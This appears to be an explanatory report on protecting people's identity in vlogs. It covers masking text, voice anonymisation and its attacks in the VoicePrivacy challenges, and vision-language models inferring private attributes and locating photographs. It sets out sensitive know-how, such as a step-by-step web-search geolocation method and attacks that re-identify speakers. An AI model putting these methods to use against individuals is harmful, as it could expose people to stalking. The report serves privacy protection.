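A solid mask is the best way to hide text. Blur is the worst, although a stronger blur hides more. Hill and colleagues could still decipher 24-point text blurred with a radius of 45 pixels, which is far too blurred for people to read. Very coarse pixelation may protect a random number, but the creator would have to judge the font, the block size, the movement and the attacker's likely guesses. A mask requires none of these judgements, and Geerling now uses one.

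Black boxes over faces do little to reduce an image's usefulness for AI training, despite the common objection that they make images less useful. When Mahloujifar and colleagues trained an image classifier, its accuracy was 75.9% with untouched faces, 75.1% with black boxes and 75.0% with blur. They did not ask viewers about the boxes. A black bar across a face changes the mood of a scene, but one across a number plate probably matters little to most people watching a vlog.

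A mask can still reveal the length of what it covers. Hill and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers measured a black bar and worked out which of several phrases fitted it. In *Story Beyond the Eye*, Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) found that tiny shifts in the remaining letters of a PDF could reveal a hidden name even after the software had deleted the text under the box. Video doesn't store letter positions as PDFs do, but a mask cut tightly around a shop's name still shows how long the name is. Covering the whole sign avoids this and leaves a margin for tracking errors.

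If the creator controls the screen or document, it is better to replace the text before recording. Hill and colleagues recommend a placeholder, which also hides the length of the original text. Someone who likes the look of pixelation can then pixelate the placeholder, because an attacker who reverses the pixelation will recover only the placeholder.

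## Altering voices: the VoicePrivacy challenges

The friend's voice remains in the vlog after her face is covered and the shop sign is masked. Ordinary editing apps can raise or lower a voice's pitch, but this does little against an attacker with speaker-matching software. Voice anonymisation, which rebuilds the speech in a different voice, protects much better, though less well than early tests suggested. In the third VoicePrivacy Challenge, a 2024 competition between such systems, the attacker did little better than guessing against the best entry. Other teams then competed to attack seven of the systems and cut the attacker's error rate by 25–44%.

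### Pitch shifting

A voice's pitch depends on how many times a second the vocal cords vibrate. A pitch shifter multiplies this rate by a fixed factor, 2^(n/12) for a shift of n semitones. Raising the friend's voice by four semitones multiplies her pitch by about 1.26, from 200 vibrations a second to 252.

An attacker can reverse the shift by trying every likely factor. Trying each semitone up to an octave in either direction takes about 25 attempts, and the attacker runs the matching program on each result. An informed attacker can instead train the program on shifted speech. Simple shifters also move the resonances of the mouth and throat, which produces a cartoon squeak, but the reverse shift moves them back. More natural-sounding shifters leave the resonances in place, so they still help identify the speaker. Neither kind changes the friend's accent, rhythm or choice of words.

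The VoicePrivacy organisers use a more elaborate effect of this sort, called B2, as one of their reference systems. Tomashenko and colleagues explain that it moves the resonances instead of the pitch, by a different random amount for each utterance. In hertz, the rule is roughly

new frequency = 2,500 × (old frequency / 2,500)^α

with α between 0.5 and 0.9. At α = 0.8, a resonance at 500 hertz moves up to about 690, and one at 4,000 moves down to about 3,640.

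B2 gave almost no protection. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker trained on B2's output had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 3.9% on untouched speech and 50% for guessing. A speech recogniser got 10% of the words wrong on B2's output, up from 1.8% on untouched speech. *LiveAnon* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that even a matching program trained only on ordinary speech had an error rate of 6.9% against B2. A pitch control that applies one shift to a whole clip is unlikely to do better.

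It may still be enough against human listeners, as the strongest shift was in the 2017 experiment with students.

### How voice anonymisation works

Voice anonymisation separates what a person says from how she sounds, replaces the part that identifies her, and synthesises the speech again. B3, another of the organisers' reference systems, is a clear example.

A speech recogniser first turns the friend's sentence into a string of speech sounds, so that "shop" becomes *sh*, *o* and *p*. A second program measures the pitch, loudness and length of each sound. A third program converts her voice into an embedding, much as face recognition does with a picture.

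B3 then replaces this embedding with an artificial one that is not too close to the original. It also multiplies the pitch and loudness of each sound by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, which disturbs her usual intonation. Finally, a synthesiser produces new speech from the original sounds and their lengths, the altered pitch and loudness, and the artificial embedding.

Other systems take the new voice from a pool of real speakers, or average the voices of many. Some use a speech recogniser's internal features instead of its transcript, because the features preserve more of the delivery, but they also preserve traces of the speaker. B5 removes some of these traces by rounding each feature to the nearest entry in a fixed list. B4 uses a neural audio codec, a program that compresses sound into a sequence of code numbers. B4 generates new codes that keep the words but imitate a sample of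 someone else's voice.

The main weakness of these systems is that they don't fully separate a speaker's identity from the rest of her speech. B3 changes the friend's voice and disturbs her intonation, but keeps the length of every sound. A person's rhythm and speaking rate help identify her, and *Exploiting Context-dependent Duration Features for Voice Anonymization Attack Systems* (Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi, 2025) presents an attack that uses such timing.

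A comparison by Miao and colleagues suggests that a speaker's delivery reveals a lot about their identity. They tested two multilingual systems related to B3 on French, Spanish, English and German. One started from the speaker's own pitch, loudness and timing, and the attacker's average error rate was 11.8%. The other predicted all three from the text alone, which raised the average error rate to 40.5%. The rise was smaller for English, from 8.5% to 22.7%.

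### The equal error rate

A speaker-matching program gives each pair of recordings a similarity score, and the attacker chooses a threshold above which a pair counts as the same person. Suppose the attacker tries the program on ten pairs of recordings by the same speaker and ten pairs by different speakers:

| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs missed | Different-speaker pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
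| 0.5 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but more misses. At a threshold of 0.6, both rates are 20%, so the equal error rate (EER) is 20%. If anonymisation worked perfectly, recordings of the same speaker would be no more similar than recordings of different people, and the EER would be 50%.

With an EER of 25% and 100 candidates including the friend, the attacker has a 75% chance of keeping her on the list, but will also keep about 25 of the other 99. One spoken sentence would therefore rarely be enough to name her, though it could be when combined with a town, an employer or a few more clips.

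### The third VoicePrivacy Challenge

Thirteen teams entered 36 systems in the 2024 challenge. Each system had to hide the speaker's identity while preserving the words and the emotion. The organisers tested privacy and intelligibility on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings. The test utterances came from 40 speakers, and the informed attacker had labelled recordings of 29 of them. The attacker also had 364 hours of altered speech by 921 other people to train the matching program.

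To measure intelligibility, the organisers ran a speech recogniser on the altered speech and counted its transcription errors. For emotion, a program sorted acted conversations into four categories (anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech), so guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

| System | How it works | EER | Word errors | Emotions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6% | 1.9% | 71% |
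| T8-1 | Transcribes the speech and has a synthetic voice read it out | 49.5% | 3.8% | 31% |
| T8-5 | Picks at random, for each utterance, between T8-1 and a voice converter | 41.3% | 3.2% | 47% |
| T10-2 | Separates voice, words and emotion in a neural audio codec | 40.4% | 3.2% | 61% |
| T9 | Blends features from several speakers and adds back the emotion | 34.5% | 2.4% | 61% |

Only six systems reached an EER of 40%, and Tomashenko and colleagues say that two of those broke the rules. The developers of one, T10-2, had not altered the attacker's training data in the required way, which may have weakened the attack and inflated the system's EER.

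Altering the voices made speech only slightly less intelligible. A 20-second vlog contains about 50 words, so an error rate of 3.8% means roughly two mistakes, compared with one in the original. Much more of the emotion was lost. T8-1 protected speakers best because a transcript contains almost nothing about the voice, but it also contains little about the mood. Software almost never recognised sadness in the output of T8-1 and four other systems, so the friend could sound indifferent when she talks about a bad day at work.

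T8-5 is a compromise, but its protection probably varies widely between sentences, which the average doesn't show. For some utterances it uses a type of voice converter that typically had an EER of no more than 10% when used alone. Sentences that went through the converter may therefore have had little protection, and an attacker with a whole vlog needs only one of them.

### Stronger attackers, lower scores

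The organisers' attacker was a single program with fixed settings, so a high EER could mean either that a system hid the speakers' identities well or that the program was too weak to identify them. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* addressed this by inviting teams to attack three reference systems and four of the highest-scoring entries. Eleven teams submitted results. The best attackers' EERs were 25–44% lower than the original attacker's, a drop of 7–18 percentage points.

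A 25% reduction would lower an apparent EER of 40% to 30%, and a 44% reduction would lower it to about 22%. Given a list of 100 candidates, the original attacker would have a 60% chance of keeping the friend on the list, along with about 40 other people. At an EER of 22%, the attacker would have a 78% chance of keeping the friend, along with only about 22 others.

The best of the seven systems still had an EER above 25%, which the organisers call moderate protection. (The conclusion of the report by Tomashenko and colleagues says that attacks reduced four leading systems to below 20%, but their discussion puts the results at 20% or more, which agrees better with the published figures.)

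Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) describe the most successful attack on T8-5 in *Attacking Voice Anonymization Systems with Augmented Feature and Speaker Identity Difference*. They trained a program on original and altered speech together, and hid random parts of the recordings so it could not rely on any single cue. They also replaced the simple similarity score with a statistical model that accounts for how much one person's altered recordings vary. The table compares their results with those of the organisers' 2024 and 2026 attackers.

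| System | 2024 attacker | Zhang and colleagues | 2026 attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12-5 | 42.8% | 27.1% | – |
| T25-1 | 42.1% | 32.8% | – |
| T8-5 | 41.3% | 24.9% | – |
| B5 | 34.3% | 27.5% | 21.3% |
| B4 | 30.3% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| B3 | 27.3% | 24.5% | 16.9% |

Most of the improvement against T8-5 came from the new way of comparing recordings, which alone cut the EER from 40.8% to 27.0%, averaged over the development and test recordings. The original attacker's embeddings must therefore have contained much of the information needed to tell speakers apart, but the attacker did not use it.

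The stronger attack also changed the ranking. T8-5, which had beaten B5 by seven points, ended up below it. T12-5 is B5 with a smoother pitch curve. Against the 2024 attacker, the smoothing seemed to add more than eight points of protection, but Zhang and colleagues' attack reduced both T12-5 and B5 to about 27%. The smoothing had apparently interfered with one attack program without making the speakers harder to identify.

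For the 2026 challenge, the organisers trained their attacker on about 9,000 hours of converted voices before adapting it to each system. The three reference systems scored much lower against this attacker. Part of the drop may come from a change in the test, which now also includes pairs of speakers of different sexes. These pairs are easier to tell apart if the anonymisation leaves traces of the speaker's sex.

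A near-perfect score can also come from an attacker that has learned the wrong thing. In *Improving the Speaker Anonymization Evaluation's Robustness to Target Speakers with Adversarial Learning*, Franzreb, Das and colleagues (2025) examined a system that always chose a replacement voice of the speaker's own sex. This gives the attacker useful information, yet the EER in the 2024 test was close to 50%. With a larger matching program, the EER fell to 22.4% in one configuration of the system and 17.0% in another.

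Franzreb and colleagues also checked what the larger program had learned. In one configuration, the replacement voice could be identified from its embeddings about 92% of the time, but the original speaker only 12% of the time. Training the program to ignore the replacement voice strengthened several attacks and reduced the EER of a same-sex version of B5 from 17.4% to 13.9%. Panariello, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *The risks and detection of overestimated privacy protection in voice anonymisation*, likewise warn that a poorly trained matching program makes a system look safer than it is.

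An EER is therefore an upper limit on the protection a system gives, because a better attacker can lower it. A mathematical guarantee would not depend on the choice of attacker. *DP-VOXLET* (2026) offers one for the speaker information it alters, and reached an EER of 41.2% in the 2024 test. Attacks developed after that test sharply lowered scores on it, so the guarantee is more interesting than the EER.

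### People whom the average conceals

Some speakers can be easy to identify even when the average EER is high. In *You Are What You Say*, Gaznepoglu, Leschanowsky and Aloradi (2025) trained a language model to recognise speakers from their words alone. Its average EER was 35%, but for certain speakers it was as low as 2%, and changing their voices would not protect them.

Audiobooks exaggerate this effect because two recordings of one reader may come from the same book and share its names and vocabulary. A vlogger who talks about the same shop, sport or illness every week gives an attacker similar clues.

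Protection can also differ by sex. One system in the 2024 challenge had an EER of 34% for women and 20% for men, while another had 24% for women and 37% for men. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) notes that the design of the attacking program can affect which speakers it re-identifies. People therefore cannot tell from a published average how well a system would protect their own voice.

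Tomashenko and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add a legal one, that the EER does not directly measure whether someone can single a person out, link records about her or infer facts about her. *VoxGuard* (2025) argues for testing against attackers who accept very few false matches, because a handful of confident identifications can do serious harm even when the average result is reassuring.

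### Identifying speakers by their attributes

An attacker can also identify someone without comparing voices. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, trained classifiers to guess a speaker's gender, age group, accent and profession from one utterance, then looked for known people with the same profile. They tested this on 72 celebrities recorded on YouTube. Going by true attributes rather than the classifiers' guesses, 39% of the celebrities had a profile that nobody else in the group shared.

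If several people matched a profile, the attacker picked one at random. If every profile had been identical, the attacker would have been wrong 98.6% of the time. On unaltered speech, the attacker's error rate was 72% when the attacker knew the candidates' true attributes, and 67% when the attacker also inferred those attributes from other recordings. On speech altered by four of the VoicePrivacy reference systems, the error rate ranged from 58% to 82%.

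The two lowest error rates are hard to believe. They imply that the attack, when given the candidates' true attributes, identified 38% of speakers after B3 and 42% after B5. A guessed profile can match the true one only if all four guesses are right, but the classifiers got the profession right for only 26% of speakers after B3 and the age group for only 36% after B5. In the other six results, the attacker identified 18–30% of speakers, compared with 1.4% for random guessing and 28–33% on untouched speech. Anonymisation therefore seems to have reduced this risk only modestly.

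Rahman and colleagues gave their attacker no copy of the anonymisation system and trained it only on ordinary speech. That may be why its classifiers often got even the speaker's gender wrong after anonymisation, whereas *VoxGuard* reports recovering gender and accent almost perfectly.

The size of the group matters more. The attack could find the friend among the 70 people who work at her company, but not in a large city, where thousands of people share any such profile. Her former partner might not need software, because her words can reveal her profession and where she comes from. An attacker with the whole video can also infer such facts from the picture.

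### From audiobooks to posted video

Most of these results come from clean recordings of one person reading aloud. *VoxAnon* (Dufour, Magron and Rouvier, 2026) used speech from YouTube instead. It compared recordings of each person from videos with different content, so that the attacker could not rely on a shared topic or room. Across four attackers, the EER was 1.2–3.6% on untouched speech and 18–31% after anonymisation with B3, B4 or B5.

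Those figures are somewhat better than the audiobook results. With the VoicePrivacy organisers' current matching program, B5 scored 29.4% on YouTube speech and 21.3% on audiobooks. Differences in topic and recording conditions between videos probably made the attacker's task harder. But Dufour and colleagues trained their attackers on only 1,000 speakers, and a large platform has recordings of far more.

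The EER varied considerably with accent. With B4, it was 12–20% for Americans and 24–29% for people with English accents, depending on the attacker. Each group had only 13 test speakers, so the exact gap is uncertain.

A system that rebuilds speech from its sounds also has to handle the traffic noise behind the friend. Tomashenko and colleagues report that few researchers have tested anonymisation on noisy or compressed recordings, and that it can distort the words in noisy, spontaneous speech. If the system removes the traffic, the creator may want to mix the original soundtrack back in quietly for atmosphere, but that would also restore the friend's real voice. A separate recording of the street is safer, as long as it contains no station announcement or other sound that reveals the place.

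The challenge systems handle one speaker at a time, and Tomashenko and colleagues say these systems cannot yet be applied directly to overlapping speech. To alter only the friend's voice in a vlog where the creator and her friend interrupt each other, software first has to work out who is speaking when. If it mistakes a second of the friend's speech for the creator's, that second will be published unaltered.

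**Lip movements.** The VoicePrivacy tests use sound alone, but in a video the new speech also has to match the friend's mouth. B3 can stay in sync with her lips because it keeps the length of each sound. A system that generates new timing hides her rhythm better but will drift out of sync. If the synthetic voice speaks 5% faster, it will be a second ahead by the end of a 20-second clip. Changing the speed to match her lips would restore some of the rhythm that the system had removed, and her visible mouth shows that rhythm anyway. The strongest voice protection therefore suits clips in which her mouth is hidden or she speaks over other images.

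**Spoken names.** A platform's automatic captions could show the name of the friend's employer. Some newer systems find names in the transcript and replace them before synthesising the speech. Tomashenko and colleagues warn that the surrounding words may still reveal the removed name. For example, "I work at the bakery opposite the station" identifies a shop without naming it. The creator should cut or rewrite the whole remark, correct the captions, and make sure nobody can lip-read it.

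### Live voice changers

Live streamers need software that alters their voices in real time. Kim and colleagues compared their own real-time system, LiveAnon, with earlier ones in the 2024 test. Against an attacker trained on ordinary speech, every system scored 47–49% and looked almost perfect. Against one trained on altered speech, the scores ranged from 15% to 32%. LiveAnon scored highest, but against the 2026 attacker it scored only 18%, about the same as B5, which does not work in real time.

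The speech stayed intelligible, with a word error rate of 4.3%, but software recognised only 44% of the emotions, compared with 70% in the original speech. LiveAnon delays the audio by half a second, or about a third of a second in a faster configuration. A streamer can delay the video to match, but in a video call the lag would make people talk over one another.

Software can alter voices fast enough for posted video. On a powerful consumer graphics card, LiveAnon takes 0.17 seconds to process each second of speech, so it could process the 20-second vlog in under four seconds.

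These scores come from research systems and don't show how well a voice filter in a consumer app works, even if its maker advertises it as anonymous. A streamer can judge such a filter by whether anyone has tested it against an attacker trained on its output. Kim and colleagues used a single replacement voice throughout and did not test whether someone could link different recordings made with it. A streamer who kept that voice for months would run the same risk as someone who reuses a synthetic face.

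## What AI models infer from 508 everyday videos

Even if a creator covers a friend's face, masks a shop sign and changes the voices in a vlog, a vision-language model can still guess someone's age, job or home town from clothes, furniture and activities. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested such guesses on ordinary photographs posted online. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested them on video and concluded that models have a "super-human" ability to infer private facts. The study's own figures do not support this conclusion once the cases in which a model gave no answer are included. In a more useful experiment from the same study, the researchers hid one kind of object at a time and measured what a model could still infer.

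### The videos and the judges

Zhang and colleagues recruited people in China through social media and paid them 5 yuan per video for up to 20 published videos each. After discarding clips that were static, blurred or unrelated to the creator's life, they had 508 videos by 58 people. Half ran for less than 26 seconds, and about four in five showed people.

The models had to infer seven facts about the creator: gender, age group, education, marital status, monthly income, occupation and home location. All except location had a fixed list of possible answers, from two for gender to 22 for occupation. In the vlog, the target would therefore be the person filming, but a platform could ask the same questions about the friend.

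The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, and all now have successors. Some received the whole video, while others received 15 frames or a single frame at a time. None received the sound. The researchers told the models to answer "unknown" if there was too little evidence.

For comparison, 60 other people judged ten videos each. They could also answer "unknown" but did so only for location, about a third of the time. Six people judged each video, so together they must have seen only about 100 of the 508. The human and model scores therefore come from different sets of videos.

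### Testing the superhuman claim

The most striking result concerns occupation. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was right 76.86% of the time, compared with 29.88% for people. But it answered in only 3.5% of cases. It was therefore right in 0.7686 × 0.035, or about 2.7%, of all cases. Out of 1,000 cases, it would give 35 answers and get 27 right, whereas people would get 299 right. (The study's results table gives a different score for this model on single frames, 45% accuracy on the 15% of cases it answered. That works out at about 7% of all cases.)

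Other results in the table confirm that the published accuracy leaves out unanswered cases. Alibaba's qwen2.5-vl-72b gave no occupation for 69.59% of the full videos, yet its listed accuracy is 46.37%. If that figure counted every video, it could not exceed 30.41%, the share it answered.

A fairer comparison uses a model that rarely declined to answer. Alibaba's qwen-vl-plus gave an occupation for nearly 92% of videos. It was right 34.77% of the time when it answered and 31.9% overall, which is two percentage points better than people. The table gives the same calculation for all seven facts. The last column shows the best result for each fact from 13 combinations of model and input, so no single model did as well as the whole column suggests.

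| Fact about the creator | People, all cases | qwen-vl-plus, when it answered | Cases it declined | qwen-vl-plus, all cases | Best model result, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 67.1% | 74.5% | 18.3% | 60.9% | 61.8% |
| Age group | 55.7% | 38.9% | 4.0% | 37.4% | 48.0% |
| Education | 38.0% | 40.6% | 5.2% | 38.5% | 40.8% |
| Marital status | 47.6% | 33.3% | 99.0% | 0.3% | 25.0% |
| Income | 22.8% | 26.3% | 4.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
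| Home location | 20.9% | 16.4% | 5.3% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| Occupation | 29.9% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% |

With unanswered cases left out, people did better than the best model on gender, age and marital status. The model did better on location, assuming that the published human score also leaves out unanswered cases. The gaps on the other three facts are two or three points, too small to mean much with about 100 videos in the human test.

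Counting every "unknown" as a failure understates the models' ability, since a forced guess would sometimes be right. Declining to answer can also make a model more useful to an attacker. Someone who wants a short list of probable nurses from a million videos would prefer a model that gives few answers and gets three-quarters of them right. But such a model is unlikely to reveal anything about any particular creator's video.

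An attacker also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to identify its correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on every fact when it was more confident, if it was given 15 frames. With full videos, that relationship disappeared for gender and reversed for education. qwen2.5-vl-72b was more likely to be wrong about an occupation when it was more confident.

Beating the human judges is weak evidence that a model has unusual ability. The judges, whose average age was 23, were strangers to the creators, and the creators' friends or colleagues would presumably do far better. The judges barely agreed with one another, and their individual scores on occupation ranged from 7% to 61%. On marital status, the group scored 47.6%, but a judge who always answered "single" would have scored about 52%. The judges also guessed that 16% of creators worked in marketing or sales, when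 fewer than 2% did.

Some of the models' scores are also close to chance. Income had six possible bands, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Alibaba's qwen-vl-max was right 18.4% of the time when it answered.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their results may understate the danger, because the creators knew about the privacy risks and may have held back revealing videos. The lack of sound may have had the same effect, since speech can reveal a person's accent and job. But the 508 videos came from only 58 people, all Chinese, and so provide only 58 sets of true answers. A model that happened to recognise one prolific creator's way of life could gain up to 20 correct answers.

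### Visible people, order and surroundings

The models' average accuracy rose from 12.15% in the videos that showed people least to 39.21% in those that showed them most. The difference was about 25 percentage points for occupation and 24 for gender. Average accuracy was also higher for close-ups (43.9%) than for long shots (36.7%).

These comparisons do not show that the visible person caused the difference. Models got the creator's age group right in 80% of fashion videos, compared with 23% of pet videos and 22% of travel videos. But a fashion video, which shows its creator for much of its length, also shows her clothes, bedroom and interests.

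A video shows what people do and in what order, which Zhang and colleagues consider an important source of private information. To test this, they shuffled the frames and asked qwen2.5-vl-72b the same questions. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.1% on marital status and from 42.9% to 39.1% on occupation, but accuracy on income rose from 17.6% to 22.7%.

These percentages are thin evidence because they must rest on few answers. In the main test, the model declined to give a marital status about nine times in ten. The percentages could come from as few as 18 correct answers out of 25 before shuffling and 11 out of 18 afterwards. Overall, showing a model the full video did not give significantly different results from averaging its results on single frames, though showing it 15 frames together improved results by about five points. It is therefore safer for a creator to assume that a handful of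 screenshots can reveal nearly as much as the whole clip.

**Surroundings.** In one video, the creator toured a shopping mall and filmed its air conditioning. The model inferred that he was an engineer aged 26–35. It estimated his income at 8,000–12,000 yuan a month because the mall was expensive but he bought nothing luxurious. Another video showed stone railings and reflections in water in slow, low shots. The model inferred from these shots that the creator was a female student, and that she was single because no companion appeared.

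Such reasoning relies on stereotypes, even when the answer is right. It also draws on things that no face or text detector would find, such as camera movement or the absence of a partner.

Video can also reveal personal information about the person filming. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) examines first-person video, in which the camera wearer's face never appears. The wearer's hands can reveal gender, race and age, and objects in the background can reveal the place and the activity. *EgoPrivacy* reports that general-purpose models could infer attributes such as the wearer's gender and race with 70–80% accuracy, even without training on such footage.

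In the 508-video study, telling a model to reason step by step raised its accuracy in inferring occupation from 32.5% to 42.9%, and location from 36.3% to 44.4%. Its score on income fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. Testing a video with only a plain question can therefore make it look safer than it would be against someone who prompts the model more carefully.

### Hiding one kind of object at a time

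The object-hiding experiment is the closest the study comes to testing obfuscation. Zhang and colleagues first prompted the model to identify which objects had led to each inference and how much each had contributed, using a fixed list that included people, phones, cups and books. For each of the ten objects that appeared most often in its answers, they then used an object detector to find every instance in the video, obscured them all and ran the inference again.

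| What they hid | Fact about the creator | Contribution the model had claimed | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Occupation | 97–100% | −7.15 |
| People | Age group | 97–100% | −5.93 |
| People | Gender | 97–100% | −4.98 |
| People | Education, marital status, income, location | 97–100% | No significant change |
| Televisions | Income | 98.0% | −4.97 |
| Phones | Home location | 92.9% | +8.59 |

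Obscuring every detected person lowered the model's accuracy modestly. The model appears to be qwen-vl-max, whose accuracy in the main test was 35% for occupation, 50% for age and 79% for gender. If those were the baselines, its accuracy with people obscured would have been about 28% for occupation, 44% for age and 74% for gender. A random guess from the 22 occupations would be right less than 5% of the time.

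The seven-point drop for occupation is much smaller than the 25-point gap between the videos that showed people least and most. Much of that gap probably came from other differences between the videos. The researchers do not specify which filter they used or how many people the detector missed, so some people may have remained recognisable.

Hiding phones made the model better at working out where the creator lived. The researchers conclude that phones had misled it, which is plausible if the model had linked them with particular cities. A creator who hid every object that looked revealing might therefore hide some that were misleading the model.

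Another possible explanation is that hiding the phones made the model decline to answer some videos it would otherwise have got wrong. Accuracy counts only the videos the model answered, and the results of this experiment do not include how often it declined. Suppose it answered 50 videos and got 20 right, an accuracy of 40%. If hiding the phones made it decline ten of the videos it had got wrong, its accuracy would rise to 50% with no new correct answers.

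The samples may also be small. The detector found phones in 63 of the 508 videos. If the test covered only those, a change of 8.59 points amounts to about five videos. With ten objects and seven facts, the researchers made about 70 comparisons. Without a correction, three or four of these would look significant at the 5% level by chance. The result for televisions and income only just met that level. The results for people are more believable because they were statistically stronger and people appeared in most of the videos.

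The experiment also shows that a model's explanation is a poor guide to what a creator should hide. The model's explanations attributed at least 97% of every inference to people, but hiding them had no significant effect on four of the seven inferences. The explanations matched the measured effects fairly well for gender, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.35 for occupation, and it was 0.17 for location, too low to distinguish from chance.

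Zhang and colleagues say they did not evaluate hiding several kinds of object together, but they also report, without figures, that accuracy almost levelled off after they had hidden more than one. If that holds up, hiding more household objects would soon stop helping. They conclude that blurring faces and removing explicit identifiers is not enough, but in interviews after the test, the human judges asked for automatic tools of that kind.

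### Newer tests with faces and objects hidden

Two studies from 2026 measured what models could infer from still pictures after obfuscation, and their results for gender differ. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026) describes a system that masks faces in portraits before users send them to an online image editor. Its developers asked Gemini, Grok and Llama to guess seven physical attributes from the pictures. Masking substantially reduced the models' overall accuracy but had little effect on their accuracy for gender.

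Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models*, found that hiding sensitive objects made a model's answers about gender, in particular, much less revealing. They blurred or masked objects in 736 pictures of famous landmarks and asked the model eight personal questions about each. The model still used buildings and other geographical clues to answer questions about location, and its answers about marital status revealed slightly more after the objects were hidden.

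The two teams hid and measured different things. A mask over the face leaves hair, build and clothes visible, which are usually enough to guess someone's gender. Chaudhari and colleagues hid any object they considered sensitive, and they scored how much personal information an answer contained, not whether it was true. The worse result for marital status may therefore reflect only made-up answers, as they suggest. They also used LLaVA-1.5, a small model that was already old. For a creator who covers only the friend's face, *PRIVATEEDIT* is the better guide.

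Neither study tested video. Sun and colleagues did, but they asked the model about the scene, not private facts.

Hiding details in one clip also leaves the other clips on the same account unchanged. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tested more than 50 models on 36 kinds of private information, concludes that the main source of the risk is reasoning, rather than perception alone, because reasoning lets models link facts from different images into a profile of one person.

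### Finding a place from its scenery

Newer models are better at working out where a picture was taken than the 508-video results suggest. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 525 outdoor photographs from around the world and removed any with famous landmarks or direct statements of the location. Google's Gemini-3-Flash placed 25.7% of them within 1 kilometre of the right spot and 58.5% within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 17.0% and 48.4% within the same distances.

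The attack costs 12–17 cents a picture. The model first lists the visible clues, without guessing the place yet. It then works down from country to region, city and street, searching the web to check each step. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5-mini where each picture was taken, its answer was within 1 kilometre of the correct location for only 7.6% of the pictures.

The clues Gemini-3-Flash used varied with how precisely it located a photograph. When it placed one within 1 kilometre, signs appeared in its reasoning in 69% of cases, small street fixtures in 66% and building style in 56%. When it found only the general region, it relied mostly on the type of environment, the plants and the climate.

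Signs can reveal a location without naming it. In one photograph, the model read the names Sephora and Blue Nile on two shopfronts and Pinstripes on a third in the distance. All three are chains, but the combination pointed to a particular shopping district in Austin, Texas. The model also used the camera angle to guess which block of flats the picture was taken from. A creator who films from her own window could reveal her address in the same way.

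Larger models did slightly better in another test. *GeoEdit* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 1,553 photographs of everyday life without landmarks. GPT-5.1 placed 29.6% of them within 1 kilometre of their true location and 61.9% within 25 kilometres. The figures for Claude 4.5 Sonnet were 26.5% and 55.4%. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), which used a small set of photographs, GPT-5 placed 20% within 1 kilometre and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 23%.

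These scores may somewhat overstate how well the models would do on new pictures. All of the photographs used by Yan and colleagues, and more than half of those used by Shi and colleagues, come from collections that have been public for years, so some may have been in the models' training data. A model can also raise its score by guessing likely places. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a test on pictures from South Korea, found that some smaller models beat larger ones at naming the city because they answered "Seoul" so often.

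The results still matter for the vlog. If a model can locate one in every four or five ordinary photographs to within a kilometre, a 20-second video of a walk past a row of shops gives it many more clues. None of these studies tested video, so they don't show how much the extra clues would help.

### Removing clues and planting false ones

Covering the most obvious clue does little, because the model can still use the others. In an example from *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o3 recognised a street in Columbus, Ohio, mainly from its Tiffany and Gucci shops. It still named Columbus after the researchers removed the Tiffany shopfront from the picture. When they instead added a plaque naming the Cuban writer José Martí, the model placed the picture in Coral Gables, Florida.

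The table shows how often models found the right place before and after different treatments. Xu and colleagues counted a location as correct if the model named the right street or city. The other two teams counted a guess within 1 kilometre as the right street and a guess within 25 kilometres as the right city.

| Treatment | Team | Model | Right street, before and after | Right city, before and after |
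|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch over the top-ranked clue | Xu and colleagues | o3 | 13.4% → 9.8% | 28.6% → 25.4% |
| Clues removed and the gaps filled in | Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% → 10.9% | 48.4% → 44.0% |
| Simple edits planned by an AI model | Yan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 29.6% → 18.3% | 61.9% → 36.8% |
| Best of three edits, which remove, replace or add a clue | Xu and colleagues | o3 | 13.4% → 3.1% | 28.6% → 9.4% |
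| Several clues changed to suggest one false place | Shi and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 17.0% → 2.5% | 48.4% → 9.1% |
| Repeated edits, each tested against a model | Yan and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | 29.6% → 2.6% | 61.9% → 5.7% |

The methods in the first two rows are closest to what a creator can do with an ordinary mask or eraser. They cut the model's street-level success by about a quarter and a third, respectively, but barely affected its ability to find the city. They may still be worthwhile, since a stalker who knows the friend's street is more dangerous than one who knows only her city.

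Masking all the text works better on some pictures. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) hid the signs, shop names and number plates in street scenes from around the world, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 then named the correct city 22–28% less often. On a second set, the drop was only 6–7 percentage points. Many of those pictures showed the insides of buildings or branches of chains, where the text offered few clues to the location. The vlog is more like the street scenes, so the creator should mask every legible sign, not just the one over the friend's shop.

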